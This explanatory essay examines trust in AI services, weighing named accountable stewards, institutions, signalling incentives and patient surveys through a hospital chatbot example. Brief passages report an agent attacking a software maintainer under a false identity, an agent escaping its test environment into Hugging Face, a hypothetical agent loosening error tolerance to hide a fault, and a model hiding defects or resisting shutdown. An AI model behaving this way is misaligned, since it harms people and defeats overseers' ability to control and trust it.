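# Named accountable humans and warranted trust in AI services

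## What does it mean to trust an AI service, and when is that trust warranted?

An AI service is AI software that an organisation offers to the people it deals with, such as a chatbot on a clinic's website or an app that tenants use to discuss a dispute with their landlord. Most current ones run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce fluent replies to almost anything. People bring serious matters to these services, and it is often unclear whom or what they are trusting. Philosophers and psychologists have written a great deal about this, but they do not always mean the same thing by "trust".

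Suppose a woman goes home after a gallbladder operation. Four days later, at two in the morning, fluid is seeping through her dressing, and she asks the chatbot on the hospital's website about it. It replies that a little leakage is normal and can wait for the morning clinic. Below the chat window are the hospital's logo and the name of her surgeon, who has taken responsibility for the service. She goes back to bed. At least one hospital has run a similar chatbot.

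She could be trusting the model that produced the reply, the company that made the model, the hospital, or the surgeon. The trouble could start with any of them. The model could give a wrong answer to a question it usually gets right. Its maker could have changed it last week. The hospital could have put it online without trying it on surgical patients, and the surgeon could have stopped reading the night's transcripts despite promising to. Real services often involve more parties. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability in language-model applications, separates the providers who supply a model from the integrators who build prompts and an interface around it, the deployers who put it to use, and the overseers. The hospital here is the deployer because it offers the service but did not build the model.

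### Trust and reliance

Trusting someone involves more than relying on them. A person relies on a stool to hold her weight, and if it breaks she may be hurt and furious, but the stool has not betrayed her. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) draws the same distinction with two people. A burglar has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and plans his break-in around it. A man in chronic pain makes an appointment with the family doctor who has looked after him for fifteen years. Both have a lot at stake in predicting what someone else will do, but only the patient trusts the person he is relying on.

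Philosophers disagree about what the patient has that the burglar lacks. Some say it is a belief about the doctor's motive, that she wishes the patient well or takes his interests into account because they are his. Others say it is a belief about her obligation, that she *ought* to help and not merely that she will. A working definition can stay neutral between these accounts. Trust means accepting vulnerability to another party in the expectation that it will do what it has taken on, so that a failure lets the truster down. Reliance means acting on the expectation that something will work, without thinking that it owes anyone anything.

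Hatherley concludes that people can rely on AI systems but cannot properly trust them, because software has no goodwill and cannot have obligations. If an AI misdiagnoses a patient who then dies, blaming the AI seems misguided, and people look instead to the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. This is convincing about the model itself, but it leaves open that the woman is trusting somebody *through* the model. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes this as trust in a derived sense.

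It also does not show what people actually do. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, point out that AI might be the wrong kind of thing to trust and that people might trust it anyway. They cite an experiment whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". So the woman may feel that the chatbot itself has betrayed her. If Hatherley is right, the woman is making a serious mistake, because she resents something that owes her nothing.

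Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that a user always trusts an AI to keep some particular "contract", and that nobody can discuss the trust sensibly until the contract is explicit. The woman might trust the chatbot on wound care but not on drug interactions, or trust its medical advice but not trust it to protect her privacy. Gabriel and colleagues add that trusting an AI's competence is different from trusting its motives. If a chatbot knew everything about wounds but the hospital had tuned it to keep people out of the emergency department, it would deserve trust in its competence but not in its motives.

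Trust also requires some risk. If she had asked about visiting hours, she would have had almost nothing to lose. Jacovi and colleagues claim that experiments asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measure neither trust nor trustworthiness. By the same reasoning, a survey reporting that some percentage of the public "trusts AI" may not be measuring trust.

### Warranted trust

Trust is a user's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of whatever she trusts. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when trustworthiness causes it. Their example is a user who trusts a program because it has an attractive interface. Attractive interfaces and good models tend to go together, since both cost money, but the interface does not make the predictions right. If the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, her trust would not change, so it was unwarranted even when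 the model was good.

One can test whether trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust a system, changing how trustworthy it is, and measuring their trust again. The size of the change in their trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Suppose a hospital replaces its chatbot's model with a much worse one and changes nothing else on the page. If patients follow its advice exactly as before, they were not responding to the model's quality. By this test, a patient can have unwarranted trust even in an excellent chatbot, in which case she avoids harm by luck.

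The test must allow for a delay. A patient at two in the morning cannot see that the model has changed, so her trust could fall only once evidence reached her, through a rise in readmissions or a warning from a nurse. Jacovi and colleagues list three sources of such evidence from outside the system: expert opinion, the system's record in use, and results on test questions. Trust based on published error rates would pass the test, with a delay as long as the hospital takes to publish them.

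A bigger difficulty for anyone interested in the surgeon is that Jacovi and colleagues built their definition for trust in a model. When a user trusts a model because she trusts its developer, they class this as trust between people, by proxy. They regard the question of whether such trust is warranted as ill-defined, because people fail for messy reasons. For example, someone able and willing to keep a promise may break it because of a cold.

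It seems possible to test whether trust in a surgeon is warranted by changing what he does, without changing his character. Suppose his name stays on the page but he stops reading the transcripts. If trust would eventually fall because the hospital or the patients would find out, it depended on his oversight. If it would never fall, people trusted the service because of his name, whether or not he was overseeing it, just as they might trust it because of an attractive interface. Warranted trust can then mean the same thing for a surgeon, a hospital or a model: it exists because the trusted party is trustworthy, and it would fall if that party were not.

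### Calibrated trust

Warranted trust concerns what would happen if the service changed, whereas calibrated trust concerns whether a user follows the service when it is right and not when it is wrong. Calibration can be scored as the share of correct advice a user follows minus the share of incorrect advice she follows. A user who follows 90 of 100 correct answers and 60 of 100 wrong ones scores 90 minus 60, or 30 points. Following the 60 wrong answers is overreliance. A user who follows every answer scores zero, as does one who ignores every answer.

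A timid user who follows 50 of 100 correct answers and 20 of 100 wrong ones also scores 30 points, although she rejects half the good advice. The score doesn't depend on how often the service errs, either. If 950 of every 1,000 answers are correct, the user in the example follows 855 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, while a user who follows every answer follows 950 correct ones and 50 wrong ones. The user who follows every answer scores zero but may still be better off, unless the wrong answers are potentially fatal.

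Some writers use "calibrated" more loosely. Everett and colleagues use it to mean that people trust a system to the degree that it is trustworthy, which is closer to warranted trust. Warranted trust can differ from calibration in the stricter sense. A patient who follows every answer from a good chatbot, but would drop it if it got worse, has warranted trust and a calibration score of zero. A retired surgeon who spots every error the same chatbot makes scores 100 but hardly needs to trust it.

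Most patients, unlike a retired surgeon, cannot check the medical advice they get, and this is a large part of what makes a service sensitive. The stakes are also high and the matter is private. A user who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will follow both at about the same rate, so her score will be near zero however sensible she is. The tone of an answer will not help her much either, since Chaturvedi and colleagues find no reliable link between how a language model's response sounds and whether it has any grounding. Her privacy is also at risk, since even if the advice is perfect, her description of her symptoms may reach someone who should not have it.

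### Accountability

If users cannot check an AI service themselves, someone else has to, and they need a reason to do it properly. This arrangement is usually called accountability, and it has four parts: an identified party, that party's duty to explain, authority to change things, and exposure to consequences.

Three of these come more or less directly from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about European Union governance that writers on AI now often cite. It describes a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an inspector or a professional body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum need not punish anyone, but without the possibility of consequences the actor is only providing information.

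The requirement of authority, which is not on that list, comes from people worried about scapegoats. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the visible human who absorbs the blame while control lies elsewhere. The surgeon would be a crumple zone if his name were on the page, he had to answer every complaint, and the medical board could discipline him, but the chatbot belonged to the IT department and he could neither correct it nor switch it off. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) therefore requires that accountable people have room to decide as well as something to lose.

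The other parts can go missing just as easily:

- **Explanation.** The surgeon can shut the chatbot down and could lose his licence over it, but nobody keeps logs, so he cannot tell the woman why she got that reply.
- **Consequences.** He explains everything and repairs the fault, and nothing would have happened to him if he had not bothered. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, call this answerability. If the record of a decision can change nothing, they write, "the name is decoration".
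- **Identity.** Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, examined an incident in which an agent running on the open-source system OpenClaw attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent went by an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator.

It is more common for a victim to be compensated without anyone being named as responsible. The woman's wound turns septic, she sues, and the hospital's insurer pays. This is one form of consequence, called liability, which is the legal duty to compensate or be punished for harm. A company can be liable without anyone learning who approved the chatbot or whether anything has changed since.

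The main obstacle to holding a chatbot itself accountable is that people cannot sanction it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, complains that people too often cannot question AI, discuss its actions with it or sanction it. The complaint about questioning is now dated, since anyone can question a chatbot at length, though nothing guarantees that its account of itself is accurate. But Nguyen and colleagues note that nobody can sue an AI system, punish it or make it feel remorse, and they think better engineering will not change this.

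### Who can bear it

That leaves people and institutions. A steward is a person who has taken on responsibility for an AI service or its answers, and a named steward, such as the surgeon, is one whom users can identify. The hospital could instead assign the responsibility to a role, such as "the surgeon on call". The role continues when someone goes on holiday or resigns, but the patient learns less about who is responsible. The hospital could also take on the responsibility itself. Bovens sees the appeal of holding the whole organisation to account, because outsiders often cannot work out who contributed what to its conduct, which he calls the problem of many hands. He still thinks it morally better to judge individuals on their actual contributions, as medical tribunals do.

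A regulator is normally the forum, the body that asks the questions, although it may itself have to account to a parliament or a court for how well it asked them. It can give the patient institutional trust, meaning trust in the rules, inspectors and penalties around a service rather than in any one person.

Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing about the laboratories that build the most advanced AI, argue that only a named person can own a decision, not a committee or a job title. Gabriel and colleagues argue that responsibility inside a modern technology company is so spread out that users cannot develop trust in individual developers, and that the organisation is the proper thing to trust. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Gabriel and colleagues have in mind engineers whom users will never meet, unlike a surgeon who has operated on them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a name mainly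 so that responsibility for a decision cannot be lost in a committee, and a name could serve that purpose even in a file that patients never open.

### Two claims about the named person

Two claims about trust in sensitive AI services are easy to confuse. The first is the psychological claim that people's trust in such a service in fact follows a particular person who will answer for it. The second is that their trust is warranted only if there is such a person. Either could be true without the other. Patients might trust a service because it displays a doctor's name, even if that doctor has no authority over it. Or they might never read the line under the chat window that names someone, and still need an accountable person for their trust to be warranted.

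Experiments can test the psychological claim by showing patients the same chatbot with and without the surgeon's name, to see whether they trust it more with the name. The experimenters can then keep the name and vary the chatbot's accuracy. It would count against the claim if trust changed with accuracy but not with the name, or if the hospital's logo worked just as well. The results may depend on whether the experimenters measure reported trust or behaviour. Everett and colleagues describe a study across several cultures in which people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but shifted their judgements about equally in response to both. A named surgeon might similarly change patients' answers on a questionnaire without changing how they act on the chatbot's advice at two in the morning.

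A survey of patients could not establish that trust in an AI service is justified only if an answerable person stands behind it. One clear counterexample would refute that claim: a service with no answerable person, whose users trusted it because it was good and would have stopped if it were not. Gabriel and colleagues suggest where to look, since they think published evidence about a system can in certain cases largely replace the need to trust its developers directly. To support the claim, one would have to find that services without an answerable person got worse and nobody noticed, or that every supposed substitute for such a person depended on some individual with the power to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues assert that this last point holds for all institutions that work. A weaker claim, that a named person makes warranted trust more likely, would survive a counterexample, and many people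 who make the strong claim would probably settle for it.

Few studies of trust in AI focus on accountability. Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI*, sorted 329 papers by topic and put 53 under explainability and transparency, 22 under technical measures such as accuracy and safety, and five under accountability.

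## Why might a named person matter?

Much of the case for making a named person accountable for a service comes from philosophers who asked how trust differs from reliance. Baier (1986) argues in *Trust and Antitrust* that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill. A person who trusts someone gives them power over something she cares about and expects them not to harm it, which is why they can betray her.

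Russell Hardin called a related idea encapsulated interest. He would trust you only if he believed that you took his interests into account because they were his. A taxi driver who brakes to protect himself also protects his passenger, but her interests play no part in his reasons. Hatherley quotes Hardin as saying that he would not trust a "fully programmed automaton", even one built to serve his interests, though he might come to rely on it heavily.

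Katherine Hawley's account of trust leaves out motives. It distinguishes trust from reliance by the trusted party's commitment, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains. Suppose someone always brings too much lunch to work, and a colleague relies on the leftovers. The colleague has no complaint on a day when there are none, because nobody committed to feeding him. Lewendon-Evans's review of *How To Be Trustworthy* notes that Hawley's later book also bases its accounts of distrust and betrayal on commitment.

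A chatbot fails all three tests. It can write "I promise to check on you tomorrow", but it has no obligation to do so. Even if the newest AI agents, which pursue goals for hours at a time, have something like motives, a motive to finish a task is not goodwill towards the person who set it.

The three accounts differ more over who could be trusted in the chatbot's place. The surgeon named on the hospital's page could meet the conditions of all three. The hospital can make commitments, since it signs contracts, but it is much less clear that it can have goodwill toward a patient beyond that of its staff. The woman with the leaking dressing probably needs a person to trust if Baier is right, but an institution is enough if Hawley is right.

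It matters that people do not mistake the software for the trusted party. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) warn in *Beyond Abstract Compliance* that designing "trustworthy" AI can shift trust from people to artefacts and hide what people and institutions are responsible for.

### Is reliability enough?

A patient might think none of this matters. She wants her wound to heal, and a chatbot that is right 999 times in 1,000 is better for her than one that is right 995 times, whoever signed for it. Hatherley cites two writers who lean this way. Alex John London holds that a system's accuracy compared with the alternatives must be a central concern, and Zachary Lipton says that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it. Hatherley answers that this is reliance, not trust. That seems true, but it doesn't weaken their argument much,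 because if reliance gets the patient better care, she can do without trust.

The trouble with this reply is that she can't check the chatbot's reliability herself. She sees only one of its thousand answers. The figure comes from whoever ran the test, chose the questions and decided to publish the result, and the model may have changed since. To rely on the chatbot sensibly, she has to believe what somebody says about it. So she may need only reliability from the software and still need something more from the people who vouch for it. This doesn't apply to every service. People can check a weather app's forecasts against the weather, and few of them feel the need for a named meteorologist.

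Reliability is also not enough when something happens that nobody planned for. In *Trust*, one of her 1991 lectures, Baier imagines a man whose bank has a standing order to send the same flowers every birthday. The flowers will arrive unless the bank collapses, but only a sour or ironic friend would say she trusts him to remember. Baier thinks that trusting a person means leaving him some discretion over how to look after one's welfare. A surgeon who notices that the chatbot mishandles a new type of dressing can switch the chatbot off that afternoon, before any rule requires it.

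### Where people meet a system

Sociologists ask how modern people manage to trust the enormous systems, run by strangers, that they depend on. Giddens (1990), in *The Consequences of Modernity*, calls trust in such a system a "faceless commitment", because laypeople have faith in knowledge they mostly lack. People also form "facework commitments", which they sustain by dealing with each other in person. The two kinds of commitment meet at what he calls access points, where a layperson encounters someone who represents the system, such as a doctor or a flight attendant.

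Giddens says everyone knows that the real object of trust is the system, not its representative. But the representative's manner still matters. Giddens thinks the calm cheer of the cabin crew probably reassures passengers as much as any number of announcements about how safe flying is.

In *Facework*, Kroeger (2017) examines how one person's conduct becomes trust in an institution. Kroeger defines facework as behaviour by representatives that shows trustworthiness and that observers can see draws on the system's rules and resources. For example, a nurse might check a patient's wristband before every dose and explain that the ward does this for everybody. The patient would see that the nurse is careful, infer that the hospital makes its nurses careful, and worry less about the night nurse she has never met. A nurse who was merely charming would win trust for herself but not much for the hospital.

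A friendly cabin crew can mislead passengers, because crews smile on badly maintained planes too. Giddens notes that experts keep much of their work out of sight, and that patients would not trust medical staff so implicitly if they knew about every mistake on the wards. Passengers' trust in an airline is unwarranted if they would go on trusting it no matter how it maintained its planes. A representative's conduct is evidence only about things that he controls or that the institution makes him do.

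The surgeon's name is an unusual access point, because Giddens has in mind people who meet in person. The woman met her surgeon before the operation, so his name reminds her of that meeting, and she may extend her trust in him to the chatbot. For a patient who has never met him, the name is closer to a certificate on a wall. The chatbot now meets the patient instead. It is calm and polite at any hour, and would be even if the hospital were badly run.

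A person might also be needed only at the start. Kroeger, in *Trusting Organizations*, treats organisations as things that can themselves be trusted, and looks at how trust between individuals turns into trust between the organisations they work for. If trust transferred this way can last, a hospital might need a trusted surgeon only to introduce its chatbot.

### Who guards the guardians?

Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that the public cannot rely on personal trust in AI. To trust a particular AI sensibly, someone would have to assess its abilities, watch how it behaved over time, and be free to refuse it. Most people can do none of this for even one system, and they never notice many of the systems that affect them. Building personal trust in each system would take too much effort, so people rely on trust in an institution instead. By "institution" Knowles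 and Richards mean the rules that companies have to follow and the resources for enforcing them, not a company. On their view, a citizen does not need to understand an AI, but she does need to know that someone has both the skill to examine it and the authority to act on what they find.

They even think that explaining to the public how an AI works could reduce trust, because it implies that checking the AI is the public's job. They suggest it would help more if regulators and companies announced when they had caught a harmful system and withdrawn it.

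This argument is convincing about AI that people encounter without knowing it, such as software that screens their loan applications. It is less convincing about the woman, who chose to open one chatbot, knows which hospital it belongs to and has met the surgeon. She can easily manage one such relationship, but her pharmacy, bank and insurer may have chatbots too, and she is not going to look into a named person for each. Knowles and Richards's argument also still requires people with authority, though the public doesn't need to know who they are.

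A difficulty with relying on such authorities predates chatbots. *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (Shapiro, 1987) begins with how people control those who act for them. If they know the person, they can choose him for his record, watch him and punish him if he cheats. They cannot do this with a pension fund or an airline, so they depend on guardians such as licensing boards, auditors, inspectors and insurers. But the guardians are strangers too, and they know more than the public does. They can lie, take bribes or ignore their own conflicts of interest. Shapiro's examples include the big firms that rated the safety of corporate bonds and charged the companies they were rating. Shapiro observes that people often respond to a failure of trust by trusting somebody else to prevent the next one. Multiple guardians may catch each other's mistakes, but one's failure may also cause others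 to fail.

A named person does not end this regress, because the surgeon answers to a medical board, and somebody has to watch the board. Shapiro also says that a long relationship with a trusted banker or insurance agent is only a "personalized smokescreen" for the collective action of the huge, changing corporation they represent. If the surgeon has no say over what the model's maker does, his name on the page might be the same kind of smokescreen. At most, he can give the patients who know him one guardian they can judge for themselves.

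### Consequences that miss the model

AI adds a difficulty to this old problem, which *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) calls accountability asymmetry. A person given authority by an institution knows that misusing it could damage his future, and this influences his decisions. If an AI system misuses the same authority, engineers can retrain the model or shut it down, but it has no career to lose, and the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it.

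DeBardeleben's main example is an AI agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could loosen the error tolerance so that the run finishes and the evidence of a real fault disappears. A scientist who did this would know that it might have consequences for her later. DeBardeleben also discusses an incident in July 2026, when an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue". People had instructed it to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its refusals and relied on containment that failed.

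One objection is that aviation works even though nobody holds an autopilot accountable; regulators and courts deal with the manufacturer and the airline instead. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but points out that liability has little effect at the moment a model acts unless it has already led the company to add controls, such as an independent check on what the model proposes. Giving a model something to lose would not clearly help either, because a model that cared about its own survival might hide its defects or resist being switched off.

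The argument is about agents that can change things, and DeBardeleben concedes that the difference may be negligible for software that only summarises. A hospital chatbot only produces text, but patients may act on what it tells them. One woman with a leaking wound went back to bed on a chatbot's advice, and if that advice was wrong, following it harmed her.

If consequences have to fall on people, it matters which people. Naming someone could help justify trust by giving that person a reason to be careful (incentive), showing users what that person knows (signal), giving users somewhere to go after a failure (recourse), or creating an obligation towards users (commitment). A company could attempt each of these without naming anybody.

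### Incentive

A surgeon who could lose his licence over a chatbot has a good reason to read its transcripts, though how much such threats improve professionals' work is an empirical question. The threat doesn't depend on patients seeing his name, because the medical board can discipline him if it knows he is responsible. If his name is published, he also risks his reputation among patients.

Companies can lose money, customers and lawsuits, so they have incentives too, but those losses may not fall on the person who made the decision. If a company pays a fine of five million for a dangerous chatbot, the shareholders bear the cost, and the manager who launched it too early may have collected a bonus and left. The company can solve this by tying someone's pay or job to the chatbot's failures, which makes that person responsible for them.

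A company also does some things better than a named person. It can pay compensation that would bankrupt a surgeon. And a surgeon who is afraid of being blamed may protect himself at his patients' expense, for example by having the chatbot send everyone with a damp bandage to the emergency department.

Baier would say that incentives don't produce trust. In her lectures she describes a wife who counts on her husband's fidelity because she controls the money and has reliable spies. She relies on him but doesn't trust him. By this standard, patients who knew that the surgeon read the transcripts only out of fear could rely on him but not trust him. On Hawley's account, his fear doesn't matter as long as he has taken on the job. Most patients would probably side with Hawley, or at least be happy to have the transcripts read.

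### Signal

A name can also be informative, even if the person does nothing after signing. Suppose half of all medical chatbots are sound, with a 2% chance of a serious failure each year, and the other half are unsound, with a 20% chance. Patients cannot tell them apart, so as far as they know, any chatbot has an 11% chance of a serious failure each year. A doctor who signs for a chatbot earns 10,000 a year but loses 100,000 in income and standing if it has a serious failure.

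A doctor who knows the chatbot is sound expects to lose 2% of 100,000, or 2,000, which is 8,000 less than the fee, and signs. A doctor who knows it is unsound expects to lose 20,000, which is 10,000 more than the fee, and refuses. Because only sound chatbots get signed, a patient who knows nothing about software can conclude that a signed chatbot has a 2% chance of failing and an unsigned one 20%. She only needs to believe that the doctor dislikes losing money, not that the doctor is kind or conscientious.

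Now suppose hospitals insure their signers for free, so a failure costs a signer only 40,000. The signer's expected loss is 800 for a sound chatbot and 8,000 for an unsound one. Both are less than the fee, so every chatbot gets a signature and patients learn nothing from it.

| Situation | Expected loss, sound | Expected loss, unsound | Who signs | Chance that a signed chatbot fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
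| A failure costs the signer 100,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | Sound only | 2% |
| Insurance cuts the cost to 40,000 | 800 | 8,000 | Everyone | 11% |
| A failure costs 100,000, but signers cannot tell which kind they have | 11,000 | 11,000 | Nobody | No signatures |
| A failure costs 600,000 | 12,000 | 120,000 | Nobody | No signatures |

With a fee of 10,000, the signature is informative only if a failure costs the signer between 50,000 and 500,000. Below that range everyone signs, and above it even the doctors with sound chatbots refuse. Insurance can push the cost too low, and so can undetected failures. If only 40% of serious failures come to light, the signer again faces an average cost of 40,000 per failure. A retired doctor with no practice left to damage might also sign whether or not the chatbot is sound.

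Signers also have to know what they are signing for. If they cannot tell sound chatbots from unsound ones, each expects to lose 11% of 100,000, or 11,000, so nobody signs, although half the chatbots are sound. Patients learn little from the signature of someone with only partial knowledge. Suppose a doctor has a test that judges a chatbot correctly only 60% of the time. After a good result the expected loss is 9,200, so the doctor signs, and patients get a signed chatbot with a 9.2% chance of failing instead of 11%. The surgeon may have this problem, since he knows a great deal about wounds and perhaps very little about language models. The engineer who does know the model has no medical licence to put at risk.

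Insurance need not ruin the signal. Shapiro reports that some people think generous cover makes the insured careless, while others reply that insurers add a layer of control, because they inspect their customers, demand records and charge more for bad risks. In the example, suppose the doctors have to buy their own insurance for the other 60,000, and the insurer can tell which chatbots are sound. It charges 1,200 for a sound one and 12,000 for an unsound one. The doctor with the unsound chatbot now expects to lose 8,000 plus the 12,000 premium, which is 20,000 again, and refuses to sign. The signature is informative again, but mostly because the insurer has checked the chatbots.

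This arithmetic doesn't require a person. A company could put up a bond of 100,000 and forfeit it if the chatbot failed, or sell the service with a warranty. It could also stake ten million, which few surgeons can. The advantage of a person is that some of what they stake is hard to insure or write off. No insurance policy will give a surgeon back their licence, whereas a company can limit its losses by putting its riskiest chatbot into a subsidiary with no assets.

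### Recourse

Beger (2025), in *Not someone, but something*, argues that trust in medicine has survived medical mistakes partly because someone is accountable for them. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a decision and argue with the explanation. Beger fears that with AI, responsibility spreads across developers, hospitals, regulators and users until nobody is clearly in charge.

The prospect of recourse gives people a reason to trust a service beforehand, because it makes a failure less harmful. If the woman knows that someone will see her quickly and pay for her treatment should the advice turn out to be wrong, she can reasonably accept the advice on weaker evidence. Complaints are also one of the main ways that failures come to light, so if they reach a person who can change the chatbot, the next patient gets a better answer. Recourse does little about harm that nobody can undo, such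 as the woman's death from the infection, for which her family could receive only an explanation and money.

A company can offer very good recourse, including a complaints office that is open at all hours. At a bad complaints office, a polite employee follows a script and has no power to change anything. A patient who complains about a hospital's chatbot needs to reach someone with authority, and a published name helps mainly because it makes her complaint harder to pass around. The hospital could achieve nearly the same by guaranteeing that every complaint reached a person who could correct the chatbot or switch it off, and by telling the patient who that was when she complained.

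### Commitment

When the surgeon puts his name to the chatbot, he takes on a responsibility, and if he neglects it, he wrongs the patients who counted on him. This commitment alone is a poor reason to trust him, because swindlers make commitments too. Patients also need some reason to think he will keep it, such as his record or what he stands to lose.

What the named person has committed to do also matters. "Our digital service is led by" followed by his name commits him to almost nothing. If the page says that he reads every night's transcripts by eight the next morning, a nurse or a journalist can find out whether he does.

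The hospital could make the same promise without naming him, by saying only that a surgeon reads every transcript by eight. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, a reply to Hawley, argues against her commitment account of trust and then suggests a fix, so the account is not settled. But it extends easily to institutions. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) applies a commitment account to politics, where citizens can hold a government to its commitments without trusting any particular minister.

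A company cannot offer goodwill as easily as a person can, so the choice between Baier's and Hawley's accounts of trust matters in practice. The surgeon remembers the woman's operation and may care how she is doing. He might phone her in the morning, although nothing on the page commits him to it. His goodwill is an advantage over a hospital's promise, but it depends on his knowing her. He does not know most of the people who use the chatbot, and he probably bears them no more goodwill than the hospital does.

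## In surveys and experiments, do people trust the person or the system?

The surgeon's name can increase trust only among patients who care whether it is given. Researchers have asked thousands of people what would make them choose or trust a medical AI. Most of this research concerns AI that doctors use, such as software for reading scans, and most participants only imagined being ill. It is therefore a weaker guide to whether people trust a chatbot they use alone.

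### Choosing between two visits

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a medical professional at a nearby clinic shows them to a booth that photographs the rash, and an AI model makes an initial diagnosis. Each respondent saw six pairs of such visits, chose one from each pair, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust each diagnosis.

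Every visit involved AI and cost the same. The researchers randomly varied six features. Three were how well the AI performed, what data it had learned from, and whether a clinician was present. The other three were whether the AI had each of these credentials: approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US; a certificate from the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious American medical centre; and a certificate from the local hospital. In this kind of study, called a conjoint or discrete choice experiment, the features vary independently, so researchers can work out how much each one affects people's choices without asking them directly.

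| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Effect on choice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
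| FDA approval | No approval | 11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certificate | No certificate | 11.1 |
| Local hospital certificate | No certificate | 7.8 |

Each effect is an average over all the combinations of the other features. The 18.4-point effect for a clinician means that people chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and about 41% of those without. In half of the pairs, both visits had a clinician or neither did, so the clinician could not determine the choice. In the other half, people must have chosen the visit with the clinician about 68% of the time.

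These results count against the claim that trust follows people and not system properties. The AI's performance influenced choices most, and trust ratings followed almost the same pattern. People also responded to certificates, which come from institutions. But the clinician mattered more than any single certificate, which is consistent with the weaker claim that a human adds something to people's trust beyond what they know about the software.

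It is unclear what the clinician added. Respondents saw only the line "Clinician present during the visit", followed by yes or no. They weren't told who the clinician was, whether she would check the AI's diagnosis, or whether she would answer for a mistake. They might have wanted a second opinion, someone to ask about the cream, or company. When Bracic and colleagues asked people to explain their first choice, about 26% mentioned the AI's performance and 23% the clinician. At least 100 people gave each of nine reasons, and having someone accountable was not one of them.

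Respondents also had information that patients rarely get. They read that an AI was "better than a specialist" and could accept this as a fact of the story, but the woman with the leaking dressing cannot assume such a claim is true. Bracic and colleagues note that clinics rarely give patients information about performance, data or governance. Patients who see only a doctor and a logo have little else to base their trust on, even if they would prefer to judge the software.

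### When responsibility is one of the options

At least two experiments have varied who is responsible for the decision. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ploug, Sundby and colleagues asked 1,027 Danish adults to choose one system, or none, from each of twelve sets of three hospital AI systems. The physician was responsible for the final decision in some systems, and the AI was in others. Who was responsible carried 46.8% of the total weight in people's choices, compared with 27.3% for whether anyone could explain the decision and 6.6% for the AI's performance.

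Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, adapted the same questionnaire for 596 people in Singapore. Responsibility again came first at 31.5%, with explainability close behind at 27.7%. Performance got about 9%.

This looks like the opposite of what Bracic and colleagues found, largely because the studies offered different options. In these studies, a feature's weight is the gap in appeal between its most and least attractive options, divided by the sum of the gaps for all features. Ploug and colleagues offered AI that performed as well as a physician, somewhat better or significantly better. They left out AI that performed worse because they thought hospitals would not introduce it, and they say including it would probably have raised the weight of performance.

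In the American figures, performance was worth 32.5 points because the scale ran from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist. As a rough check, if the scale had started at "as good as a general practitioner", performance would have been worth 13.4 points (32.5 minus 19.1), less than the clinician's 18.4. So the American and Danish answers may reflect similar preferences. People seem to want an AI at least as good as an ordinary doctor, and beyond that to care more about having a human involved than about further gains in accuracy.

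The Danish result is still weaker evidence that people want a named person than it looks. The alternative to a responsible physician was a responsible AI system, and since nobody can sanction software, respondents may have read that option as "nobody is responsible". They might have been just as happy with a responsible hospital, but that wasn't an option. "Responsible for the decision" can also mean that the physician makes the decision, not that she answers for it afterwards, and someone who dislikes machines making decisions would choose the same way.

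Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 studies of this type, and only five included a feature that they classed as responsibility. Responsibility ranked as the most important feature only in the Danish and Singaporean studies. Across the review, how well the AI worked was the most important feature in 17 of 30 uses of AI. Zhang and colleagues warn that a feature can look unimportant when a study tests only a narrow range of values for it. In one study, the waiting time for a diagnosis ran only from 0 to 30 minutes, while accuracy ran from 60% to 100%.

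In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2025), Pearce, Carter and colleagues asked 802 Australian women to choose between screening programmes. Raising the AI's accuracy from beating 75% of radiologists to beating all of them, the full range offered, increased a programme's value by 0.55 on the study's scale. Using the AI alone instead of two specialists who could see its results lowered the value by 1.15. Moving ownership of the algorithm from the Australian health department to an international company that profits from it lowered it by 0.84. On average, no gain in accuracy within the range offered could make up for either change, though an average can hide large differences among the women.

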